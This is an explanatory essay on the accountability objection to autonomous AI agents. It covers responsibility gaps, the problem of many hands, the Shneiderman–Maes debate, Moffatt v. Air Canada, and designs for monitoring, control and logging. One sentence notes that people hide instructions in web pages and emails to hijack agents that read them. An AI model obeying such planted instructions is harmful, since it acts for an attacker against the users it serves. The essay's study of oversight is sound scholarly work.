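# The Accountability Objection to Autonomous AI Agents

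## What the objection says, and what it means to answer for a machine

The accountability objection is an argument in the ethics of technology against building AI agents that act without human direction. Its defenders, among them philosophers and software designers, argue that such agents make it unclear who answers for the harm they cause and encourage people to stop using their own judgement. Versions of the objection go back to the 1990s. Critics have since raised it against autonomous weapons and cars, and most recently against the language-model agents that companies use for office work and programming.

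### Agents and degrees of autonomy

An autonomous agent is a computer system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps without a person approving each one. A program that reads a complaint, looks up the order and pays out money is an autonomous agent, but one that drafts a reply for a clerk to send is not.

However, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model itself directs how it does a task and which tools it uses. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, and autonomy as one of five dimensions along which systems differ.

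*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. It ranks five levels by what the user still does. At the lowest level, the user plans and decides, and the agent helps when asked. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant who gives feedback and preferences, then an approver, and finally an observer. The same model, with the same tools, can work at any of these levels. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised. The paper therefore calls autonomy a design decision. If it is right, a developer who accepts the objection can keep capable systems but must stop letting them run unattended. It also follows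 that somebody chose the agent's level of autonomy, and that others can ask that person why.

In moral philosophy, "autonomy" means a person's capacity to act on their own motives and control their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) distinguishes this from the engineer's sense, and reports that most philosophers do not regard present computers as moral agents that could bear responsibility. An agent can be highly autonomous in the engineer's sense even if it would make no sense to blame it.

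### What "responsible" can mean

The question "who is responsible?" runs together several things that the objection needs to keep separate.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A person usually counts as causally responsible if the outcome would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. Many people pass this test for any one accident, and so can causes that aren't people, such as the weather. Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a study of blame in large organisations, adjusts the test to rule out the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If that excuse cleared one official, it would clear all the others too, and no one would be responsible.

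To be blameworthy, a person must deserve criticism for a harm as well as cause it. Accountability is separate from blameworthiness and, as defined in the study of government, is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask and to bear consequences for it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one, because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency is also insufficient, because publishing a record does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. By this standard, a complete log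 of an agent's actions makes accountability easier but is not enough to establish it.

Bovens observes that in a democracy, accountability runs backwards along a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Those in the middle answer to the people above them and demand answers from the people below. The accountability chain of an AI agent is the series of people and organisations, from developer to user, whose decisions led to the machine's action and whom others can ask to answer for it. The agent is an odd last link because it can produce an explanation but, as critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out, a computer cannot suffer, so no one can punish it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 to call such systems accountable anyway, because people can modify or delete a program that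 behaves badly. The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied that treating programs this way draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. Her reply seems right for present purposes, since deleting a program doesn't give the injured party an apology or any money.

Legal liability, finally, is a duty that a court or regulator can enforce, usually a duty to pay. It often depends on fault, as in negligence. Under strict liability, those responsible must pay for the harm whether or not they were at fault, so a company can be liable even when nobody has reason to blame it. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for damage that defective products cause to natural persons. The European Parliament's summary of the directive includes software among these products. According to the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the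 new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service later than 8 December 2026.

### Control, knowledge and many hands

Philosophers usually place two conditions on blame. One is the control condition, which says it is fair to blame people only for what they could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) points out that if a woman steps on your toes because someone pushed her, the urge to blame her disappears.

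The other condition concerns knowledge. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his finger, but he did not know what he was doing. If he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or overlooked a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers would no longer excuse him, because his ignorance would be his own fault.

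Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen to be blamed for harm, and much of the argument about AI agents depends on the answer. Some require the person to have foreseen an event of exactly the kind that occurred. Others require only that the person foresaw that somebody might get hurt. Thompson takes a position close to the second for people who run organisations, holding that an executive need not have foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, provided that mistakes of that kind were probable. The first view excuses a developer for almost anything an agent does in an unfamiliar situation, but on Thompson's view a developer who knows that agents sometimes pay the wrong person cannot use the excuse that they didn't foresee a particular wrong payment.

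The control condition also causes trouble if taken strictly. Suppose two careful people forget to have their brakes checked, the brakes fail, and only one of them finds a child in the road. Most of us blame that driver more, although neither driver controlled where the child was. The philosopher Thomas Nagel extended the point to people's circumstances and characters, which they do not control either, until no one could be blamed for anything. An argument against AI agents therefore needs a moderate version of the condition, in which partial control supports partial blame.

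Even when these conditions are met, it can be hard to hold any one person responsible for what many people jointly brought about. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. He later wrote that "the profusion of agents obscures the location of agency", and by agents he meant people. Helen Nissenbaum and others applied the idea to computing in the following decades. Their standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and a weak response to accident reports all contributed, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person. The Therac-25 was not an autonomous agent, so the problem can arise without machine autonomy, and a case against autonomy has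 to show that autonomy makes the problem worse.

Bovens lists four ways round the problem. A forum can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He finds the last the fairest. Thompson agrees that individual blame can go much further than people suppose, but argues that everyone's proper shares may still add up to less than the harm. He proposes appointing named overseers with a duty to find and correct dangerous structures, so that people will know whom to blame next time.

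The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Either can lead to accountability diffusion, in which responsibility is spread over so many parties that nobody can make any of them answer, or nobody does. Fragmentation looks easier to repair, because a contract or statute can make one party responsible for the whole outcome.

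### The two arguments

With these terms the objection divides into two arguments. Call the first the argument from unanswered harm.

1. The more autonomously an agent works, the less people control and foresee what it does. (Empirical)
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control and foresee. (Moral)
3. Some of what autonomous agents do will be seriously harmful. (Empirical)
4. So there will be serious harms for which no one can fairly answer. (From 1, 2 and 3)
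5. It is wrong to build systems that produce such harms. (Moral)
6. So people should not build autonomous agents.

The step to line 4 is the weakest. Line 2 is about blame, and line 4 is about answering. A company can owe an explanation and compensation for something that was nobody's fault, and strict liability exists to secure the compensation. Defenders of the argument can reply that a "responsibility gap" remains, the term the philosopher Andreas Matthias used in 2004 for a harm that it seems someone should be responsible for, although no one fairly can be. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate that followed, identifies the problem as a lack of moral responsibility, which a legal duty to pay does not supply. A bereaved family may want someone to have been in the wrong, and to admit it. The reply has force, but it narrows the claim to a lack of deserved blame, and perhaps of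 a sincere apology, since explanation and payment remain possible.

Line 5 needs limits too. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel, and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. Few people conclude from this that no one should run a ferry company. A defender of line 5 must therefore argue that autonomous agents cause more such harms, or worse ones, than other permitted activities do, or that the agents' benefits do not make up for the harms.

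The second argument, from abdication of judgement, does not depend on anyone's coming to harm.

1. People who hand decisions to an autonomous agent tend to stop weighing those decisions. (Empirical)
2. Some of the decisions are ones that they remain responsible for and ought to weigh themselves. (Moral)
3. It is bad to stop weighing such a decision, even when the agent decides well. (Moral)
4. So autonomous agents do a kind of damage that a good outcome does not cancel, and this is a reason not to build them for such decisions.

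The record of older machines offers some support for the empirical premise. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy their captains deferred to the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis tracking system. The encyclopedia also describes the opposite failure, in which an operator of the Therac-25 had seen so many cryptic error messages that she came to ignore them. Because people trust machines too little as well as too much, their deference to an agent should be measured case by case.

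The premise that a good outcome does not cancel the loss is harder to test. Some cars have a lock that keeps the engine off until the driver passes a breath test. Critics complain that such devices take away people's ability and right to make deliberate decisions. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek answers that laws, norms and artefacts already shape what everyone can do. Hardly anyone will mind losing the choice to drive drunk. Giving up the decision on a defendant's sentence is a more serious loss, and judges in several American states have relied on risk scores whose calculation they did not fully understand. The second argument is persuasive for decisions like sentencing but weak against an agent that sorts invoices.

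### A refund, link by link

In a hypothetical case, a clothes shop uses an agent to handle returns. The agent reads messages, looks up orders and issues payments without an employee approving each payment. The shop owes a customer £120 for a coat she sent back, but the agent matches her parcel to another customer with the same surname and pays him instead.

Four questions apply to each link in the accountability chain:

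1. Can the customer, or anyone acting for her, identify the party?
2. Could that party have foreseen the harm and prevented it?
3. Must it explain itself to anyone?
4. Does it bear a consequence?

The question about identity comes from the literature on many hands, the one about foresight and prevention from the conditions on blame, and the other two from Bovens's definition of accountability. No single author proposes all four. This report uses them to compare the cases that follow.

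| Link | Identifiable? | Could foresee and prevent? | Must explain? | Consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the language model | Yes, though hardly the engineer | The kind of error, yes; this payment, no | To the agent's developer, if their contract provides for it | Probably none |
| Developer that built the agent | Yes | Yes, by requiring a matching order number | To the shop | Repair work, perhaps a claim for the loss |
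| Shop, as deployer | Yes | Yes, by testing and regular checks | To the customer and the regulator | Must still pay the customer; may face a fine |
| Employee supervising returns, as operator | By the shop | Only with the time and means to check | To a manager | A reprimand, deserved or not |

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, makes a business responsible for what its agent does just as for what an employee does, even if another firm supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The authority also wants someone with appropriate experience to review refund exchanges regularly, so a shop that skips these reviews can be faulted for a specific failure.

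Whether there is also a moral gap is less clear. *Responsibility Gaps* sets out the conditions of the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who finds a gap only when something less than a full moral agent does a thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same would have been responsible. The refund meets the last condition, because a clerk who confused two surnames would have had to answer for it. If the shop skipped its checks, the refund fails the middle condition, because the shop is responsible. If the shop tested the agent well and reviewed its work, and the mistake was a freak error, the customer still gets her money, but there may be nobody to blame. Autonomy therefore affects the table's column on foresight and prevention much more than the others. An approval step would formally change that column by giving the employee a chance to catch the mistake. If she clicks through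 hundreds of payments an hour, she has that chance but doesn't use it, and the second argument applies to her.

A real dispute over a refund turned out differently on the last two questions. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger in British Columbia had relied on the airline's chatbot, which only gave information and so was simpler than an autonomous agent. According to its reply, he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline ruled out claims after travel on another page of its website. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$812.02.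 An airline representative had earlier admitted to "misleading words", but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The passenger got most of the partial refund he had claimed, but did not learn how the mistake had happened.

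## The 1990s debate over software agents that act for their users

In the 1990s software companies began to promote programs that would learn a person's habits and then sort mail, choose news or shop for them. Several user interface designers objected. They worried less about whether anyone would be held accountable for harm than about how letting a program decide for them would affect people. Computer scientists had raised similar doubts about earlier machines.

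### Decisions to keep from computers

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversational program ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Just Tech's short account of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation that can in principle be programmed. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotion and other things that can't be quantified. Weizenbaum allowed that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he wanted people to keep important decisions away from computers because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. The University of St Andrews' teaching slide *What computers shouldn't do* gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. It adds a second reason, that large AI programs are incomprehensible. Someone may know how a chess computer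 works and still not know why it made a particular move.

Better tools might one day make programs comprehensible, so only computers' lack of compassion could justify a permanent ban. The philosopher James Moor took a more flexible view in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted people to test, case by case, how competent a computer was and the consequences of relying on it. He ruled out computers only for decisions about our basic goals and values.

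In 1992, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that computers cannot be moral agents, because they lack intentions, but that some designs create the illusion that people have handed responsibility over to the computer. The illusion is especially strong with what they called closed-loop systems, which make a decision and carry it out without human oversight. In an open-loop system, the computer recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it.

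Friedman and Kahn take their main example from intensive care. *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) had compared a computer model with two clinicians and the unit's nursing sisters. Every day the staff judged whether each patient would die or had an unknown outcome, while the model analysed trends in the patient's physiology. Friedman and Kahn imagined a hospital that adopts such a model for advice only. As its reputation grows, the staff begin to act on its predictions almost automatically, and even an experienced doctor finds it hard to disagree. The software hasn't changed, but the open-loop system has become a closed-loop one in practice.

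The story is hypothetical, but it shows a weakness in any rule that only requires a person to approve a machine's proposals. Doctors are still developing aids for the same decision. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* that a model may help standardise decisions about continuing or withdrawing life support, which vary considerably among European intensive-care units. Consistency is valuable, but a doctor who departs from such a model will probably have to explain more than one who follows it.

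Friedman and Kahn recommended open-loop designs and wanted users to help design the systems. They also favoured interfaces that let people handle files and objects directly, so that no imaginary assistant seems to stand between the user and the result.

### Lanier's five steps

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation* (1995), called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". His targets included Microsoft's Bob, a program with cartoon helpers, and Apple's Newton, a handheld computer. He thought that agents make people "redefine themselves into lesser beings", and he set out how this happens:

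1. The user defers to the program because it is supposed to be "smart" and "autonomous".
2. The user starts to think of the program as a person, much as a child does with a teddy bear.
3. The user then starts to think of himself or herself as something like the computer.
4. The user keeps to the categories that the computer offers and does not notice the loss. Music becomes whatever fits MIDI, a digital format for notes.
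5. An agent makes all this worse because it contains a model of its user, who unconsciously sticks to behaviour that the model can represent.

For example, an agent might detect that someone reads about Balinese ritual, classify this as an interest in travel, and offer a travel game show. If the person watches it, the agent has more evidence of that interest.

Lanier offers little evidence for the sequence beyond inviting readers to watch Newton owners contort themselves to make the product look clever. Researchers have since measured the first step, deference to machines, in experiments. A study from the same year, *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), bears on the second step. It reports interviews with 29 male computer science students at a Californian university, 83% of whom attributed decision-making or intentions to computers. But every student who thought that computers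 make decisions also thought that they make them differently from people, so these students did not simply take the computer for a person.

Friedman and Millett also described two accidents to the students. In one, a computer gives a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a computer rejects a qualified job applicant. About a fifth of the students consistently blamed the computer, and it made no significant difference whether the system ran alone or an expert with authority oversaw it. This gives the accountability objection only weak support, because nearly all their reasons for blaming the computer were that it took part in the events, which is causal responsibility. They blamed people mostly for falling below a reasonable standard, such as by being negligent. With so few students, the study can show that some technically educated people talk of blaming computers, but not that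 they excuse the people involved.

The third step, in which users come to think of themselves as computers, is the most speculative. Weizenbaum had made a similar claim about whole societies in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, writing that computers had "reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanistic image of human beings (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*). Neither he nor Lanier explained how to test this.

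One of Lanier's lesser complaints has held up better. He predicted that if people saw the world through agents, advertisers would try to bribe or hack the agents. People now hide instructions in web pages and emails to hijack the agents that read them.

### Is an agent only a filter that someone trusts?

Lanier also claimed that an agent differs from an editable filter only in the psychology of its user. In his view, a reader who can open a news program's list of her interests, strike out "travel" and add "anthropology" is using a tool. If she cannot see the list and trusts the program to know her, she is using an agent, although the code may be almost identical. Lanier wrote that he would be satisfied if developers let people edit what their agents do, but that the user would then have "murdered the agent by exposing its murky guts to sunlight".

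This is plausible for a news filter, which only shows articles that the reader can ignore. It doesn't hold for a system that acts over many steps. Suppose two shops run the same refund agent. One manager studies its instructions and reads its records, and the other leaves it alone. In both shops, the agent looks up an order, picks a customer and sends the money before the manager sees anything. Feng and colleagues' account implies that letting the agent pay without approval is a design decision, and the agent keeps that permission however the manager thinks about the program.

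Agents have also become harder to edit. A user can rewrite a current agent's instructions, delete its stored notes or cut off its access to a bank account. But nobody can read through the billions of numbers in the underlying language model and strike out a mistaken assumption the way Lanier's reader could strike out "travel".

Lanier was right on the narrower point that how well people understand a system often depends on whether they bother to look, and that calling it intelligent gives them an excuse not to. His view is also awkward for the accountability objection, because if an agent is only a way of using a program in which the user gives up his or her own autonomy, the user can still be blamed. Lanier's essay therefore supports the argument from abdicated judgement but, if anything, counts against the argument from unanswered harm.

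### Shneiderman's case for control

Responsibility was central to Ben Shneiderman's objection. In 1993 Shneiderman, who directed a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, opposed calling computers "intelligent", partly because he thought users who believed it would feel less responsible for failures. He collected newspaper headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", which he thought absolved the human operators.

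Shneiderman's alternative to agents was direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982. In such an interface, people see the objects they are working on, act on them by pointing or dragging, see the result at once and can reverse it. A person who drags a file into a picture of a bin knows what has happened and who did it. In his 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he called "the clear placement of responsibility for failures" a critical issue for designers. He complained that promoters of agents usually avoided the subject and rarely gave users a way to monitor what an agent did.

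That year he debated Pattie Maes, who led research on software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory, at two conferences. The ACM (1997), the computing society that held the larger one, summarised his side beforehand as the view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. The published excerpts, Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), put more weight on responsibility, which Shneiderman named as the central issue. He reasoned that users who can see what is happening can predict and control it, and that people in control can answer for what they decide. Seeing and controlling what happens are close to knowledge and control, the two conditions that philosophers place on blame, and he wanted designers to make sure that users met them.

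Shneiderman's best example was a display of data on 4,700 young offenders in Maryland. It plotted each one's age against the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and viewers could see that many cases had taken far longer. The display also showed some odd lines of points, which his team first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found a group of youths whom the police had brought in on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns that people see in a tenth of a second.

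Current models can find many such patterns without being told what to look for, so this part of his argument is weaker now. His point about responsibility does not depend on it. An official who has seen the late cases on a screen cannot claim that he did not know about them. If an agent had cleared the backlog without telling him, he might never have learned that his department was breaking its own rules.

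But seeing and controlling may not be enough to keep people responsible. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do through it. She also described the American Patriot missile system in Iraq, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and said they had too little training. The system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The power to veto did not give the operators the understanding that Shneiderman's argument requires.

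### Maes's reply

Maes wanted programs that use information about their user's interests, act without being prompted, and keep running while the user does something else. Many of her laboratory's agents only made suggestions. Letizia, for instance, scanned pages linked from the one on the screen and pointed out links that might interest the reader. But Kasbah's agents, which were autonomous by the definition used here, negotiated sales. A student selling a CD could set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a time limit of two months, and the agent would then haggle with other agents on its own.

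She gave three reasons why people would need such help. Computers now gave access to a huge, constantly changing network, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of. She said that when the load gets too high, people have to delegate, as a professor does with students or assistants, and that more sliders and buttons do not help someone who has no time to use them.

Maes answered the charge that delegation means giving up control with the example of a car mechanic. She tells the mechanic to fix her car without knowing exactly how it will be done, and doesn't mind as long as the result is satisfactory. She gives up control over the details, but not all control. She accepted Lanier's point that people who don't fix their cars never learn how, but she would rather learn other things. Friedman and Nissenbaum's *User Autonomy* (1996) had defined a user's autonomy as the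 capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Maes gives up none of her autonomy at the garage under that definition, because she wants the car fixed without having to fix it herself.

The comparison with a mechanic is less reassuring about accountability. If the brakes fail on the way home, the customer can go back to the mechanic, who must explain the repair and may have to pay for the damage. She can ignore the details of the repair partly because someone else is accountable for them. A software agent cannot be held accountable in this way, so its developer or deployer must be. A garage that uses a repair robot can still answer to its customers, but a person who runs a free agent on a home computer may be both its user and its deployer, and so have to answer for its mistakes himself.

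Maes held that users had to understand what an agent does and what its limits are, and that they had to be able to take over or bypass it. She also kept to tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. She agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she did not see why the problem was specific to agents "as opposed to software in general".

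She was partly right on that last point. The Therac-25 shows that ordinary software can spread blame over many people, but a spreadsheet does not take a further step that its user has never seen. The longer an agent works alone, the more actions it takes that the user did not know about when handing over the task. Kasbah limited this problem by letting sellers set their lowest price in advance, so they could not lose more than they had agreed to risk, whatever the agent did.

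### Blame for the blurred photographs

During one of the debates, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and when Shneiderman looked through the slides later, almost all were unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat did not know this and had pointed it at the stage in general, so it had focused on a poster in the background.

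Shneiderman accepted part of the blame for failing to instruct Wexelblat. He suggested that Wexelblat might also be partly to blame as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer too, because the camera gave no proper feedback about where it was focusing.

He told the story to show that agents don't always do what people expect and that using them well takes some knowledge. It also shows that blame can be assigned when the facts are clear. Although the camera focused automatically, Shneiderman still found people to blame. All three parties were identifiable, and each could have prevented the failure with a simple step. In Braham and van Hees's terms, responsibility was fragmented, but there was no void.

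Other features of the case also made this easy. The camera automated only one kind of choice, using a fixed rule that its owner knew. The loss was small, and the injured party was partly at fault and had no reason to protect himself. This is harder when an agent has taken two hundred steps through other companies' systems and the parties may have lawyers.

### Monitoring, control and logging

Researchers soon looked for ways to combine the two approaches. Maes had already called them complementary. Shneiderman had conceded "half a point" by accepting clever adaptation below the surface, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Eric Horvitz then proposed principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation and illustrated them with Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings.

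By 2007 Shneiderman accepted that some machines must act without waiting for a person, among them pacemakers and airbags. Early airbags saved an estimated 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States, but they may also have killed 25 to 50 children a year by inflating in low-speed crashes. After this became clear, manufacturers improved them and let drivers change the settings when a child sat in front. Shneiderman reminded designers, programmers and operators that they remained legally liable for systems that they called autonomous, and asked for three features:

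- Monitoring shows operators what the system is doing and what state it is in.
- Control lets them intervene, by anything from a simple shutdown to a change of goal.
- Logging keeps a record, so that people can trace a failure to its cause and compare many operations.

In the misdirected refund case, a log would show afterwards that the agent had matched a surname and ignored the order number. To stop the payment, an employee would have had to be watching at the time and able to intervene. Logging is the easiest of the three to provide for an agent that works fast, but it helps only after the harm, and a forum, in Bovens's sense, must still examine the log.

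Shneiderman's later proposals partly meet this difficulty. In 2021 he looked back on the debates with Maes and granted that both views had value, but he called it dangerous to begin a design from machine autonomy. He wanted every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder, and companies to report their failures and near misses. He also called for independent bodies, modelled on the American National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate serious accidents. Such a body is the kind of forum that Bovens requires, although its power to impose consequences may be limited.

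Shneiderman's evidence against putting autonomy first is weaker than his remedies. He cites stock-market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that investigations of the Boeing crashes also pointed to human errors, organisational culture and a lack of training. A company with those faults can build a dangerous machine whatever its design philosophy. Shneiderman thinks that no weapon should be fully autonomous, but he does not ask for a general ban. Other researchers went further in 2025 and called on developers not to build fully autonomous agents.

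The agents in use in 2026 have shown that Maes was right about delegation. People hand over work because they lack the time to do it, and they describe it in ordinary sentences. Shneiderman was wrong to doubt that vague statements of goals would usually be effective, but he was right, and Maes agreed, that users need to see what an agent is doing. Neither had to deal with an agent that takes too many steps for anyone to follow as they happen.

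In 1999 the philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguished keeping the power to override a computer in each case from reviewing its work periodically, as a patient relies on a doctor from day to day but may reconsider the arrangement. A shop could combine the two by requiring approval for refunds above £100 and having someone check a sample of the rest every week. The suitable mixture depends on how much harm mistakes do and whether anyone can undo them. Maes kept to tasks where mistakes did little harm, and Shneiderman's direct manipulation relies on reversible actions. Both conditions allow an agent to edit a copy of a document but rule out deleting the only copy while its user is asleep.

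## Learning machines whose makers cannot predict them

Pattie Maes had asked why responsibility should be a special problem for agents and not for software in general. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave an answer that philosophers still debate. Some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, and nobody, including their builders, can predict exactly what they will do. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for these machines' actions.

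### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. We hold the operator responsible for the results when a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer responsible when it doesn't. Matthias explains both habits by control. Because the manual describes what the machine will do, the operator can use it predictably, and responsibility passes to the operator along with that control. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. We blame someone who burns down his house with a normal candle, but we blame the maker if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society blames no one and bears the cost.

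Matthias does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, in response to what it meets.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
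4. So neither is responsible for the harm it does there, and nobody else is either.
5. Society must therefore give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.
6. Giving them up is not realistic, so society faces a responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a set of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor office tower. The software that controls them learns from the traffic by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it should learn to stop. Suppose that a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his company. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since the sale. There may be a mathematical proof that waiting times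 will approach the best possible average, but the proof does not cover any particular wait. The manufacturer also cannot remove all the errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

Matthias describes four types of learning system and explains how each takes control away from its maker:

- Symbolic systems, such as programs that diagnose faults in motors, store their knowledge as explicit rules. The programmer no longer sets the order in which the program applies the rules, but can still read and correct them.
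- Neural networks store what they learn in the strengths of many connections, so there is no list of facts to inspect. The maker can only try out test cases and look at the output. With reinforcement learning, even the tests go out of date, because the network keeps changing in use.
- Genetic algorithms start from random solutions, discard the bad ones and recombine the good ones. The designer still chooses the symbols that make up a solution. In genetic programming, however, the result is itself a program, which no person wrote.
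- Autonomous agents, such as web-searching programs and robotic pets, work out of their maker's sight. The maker may not hear of a fault until it is too late to intervene.

Supervision will not always restore control. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, or use information that the person lacks. Others are needed only because nobody qualified is available to do the work or check the results. Matthias, for example, discusses a program meant to look for lung cancer in tissue samples in rural areas without an experienced pathologist.

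Language-model agents combine the difficulties of neural networks with those of autonomous agents. What they read and the notes they keep affect what they do next, even though they do not usually retrain themselves as they work. Step 3 is therefore at least as plausible for them as for the lifts. The argument's problems are in steps 1 and 4. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, and his first critics began by separating them.

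### Responsibility without control

Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini agree in *Learning robots interacting with humans* (2008) that there are limits to how well anyone can predict a learning robot. But according to Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), they reject the control condition because people already have ways of assigning responsibility that do not depend on control. Johnson's example is strict liability.

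Two of the three had published a version of this argument earlier. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) point out that courts hold parents responsible for damage caused by their children, owners for their pets, and factory owners for their workers. Producers of goods must often pay for damage because they expect to profit, on the old legal principle that whoever takes the benefits also bears the burdens. In such cases, a society decides which kinds of damage it can tolerate and who should pay for them, without needing to find a guilty party first.

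This is a good reply to Matthias's claim that makers cannot be liable, but it does not address his moral claim. Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that they are shifting from moral responsibility to another traditional kind. The example of parents is also weaker than it looks, because parents are responsible in certain circumstances for failing to educate or supervise a child properly, and they have some control over that.

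According to Johnson, Michael Nagenborg and colleagues argued in 2008 that engineers have a professional duty to take responsibility for dangerous products, and that an engineer who denied responsibility for a learning machine because it was uncontrollable would seriously breach professional standards. Unlike strict liability, this duty gives people something to blame the engineer for.

But a machine can cause harm even when its engineers have done their duty. The programmer of Matthias's cancer test has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If everyone knew the test's limits beforehand and it tells a healthy patient that she has cancer, it is hard to name a standard that the programmer failed to meet. Professional duty also gives only partial protection. Johnson observes that engineers' legal liability applies at least to licensed engineers who sign off on drawings,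 whereas people can build and release a software agent without a licence.

### A gap that people would have to choose

Johnson thinks the whole debate rests on a mistaken picture of technology, in which each technical advance leads to the next until uncontrollable machines arrive. Research on how technologies develop has found that funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence what people build and use. She mentions a 2012 report for the American defence department that put less weight on making robots autonomous and more on having them support human decisions.

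According to Johnson, a responsibility gap would take two separate choices. People would have to use machines they could not control and also agree that nobody answers for those machines, and the first choice does not commit them to the second. Johnson adopts Bovens's account of accountability and adds that the duty to explain depends on norms that people can negotiate. She sees good reason to keep holding humans accountable, because this pressures developers to make their products safe.

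Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) takes the same position, attributing any future gap to "human decisions to deploy technologies without knowing how they will behave". It recommends settling questions of responsibility early in development, before design decisions rule out some answers.

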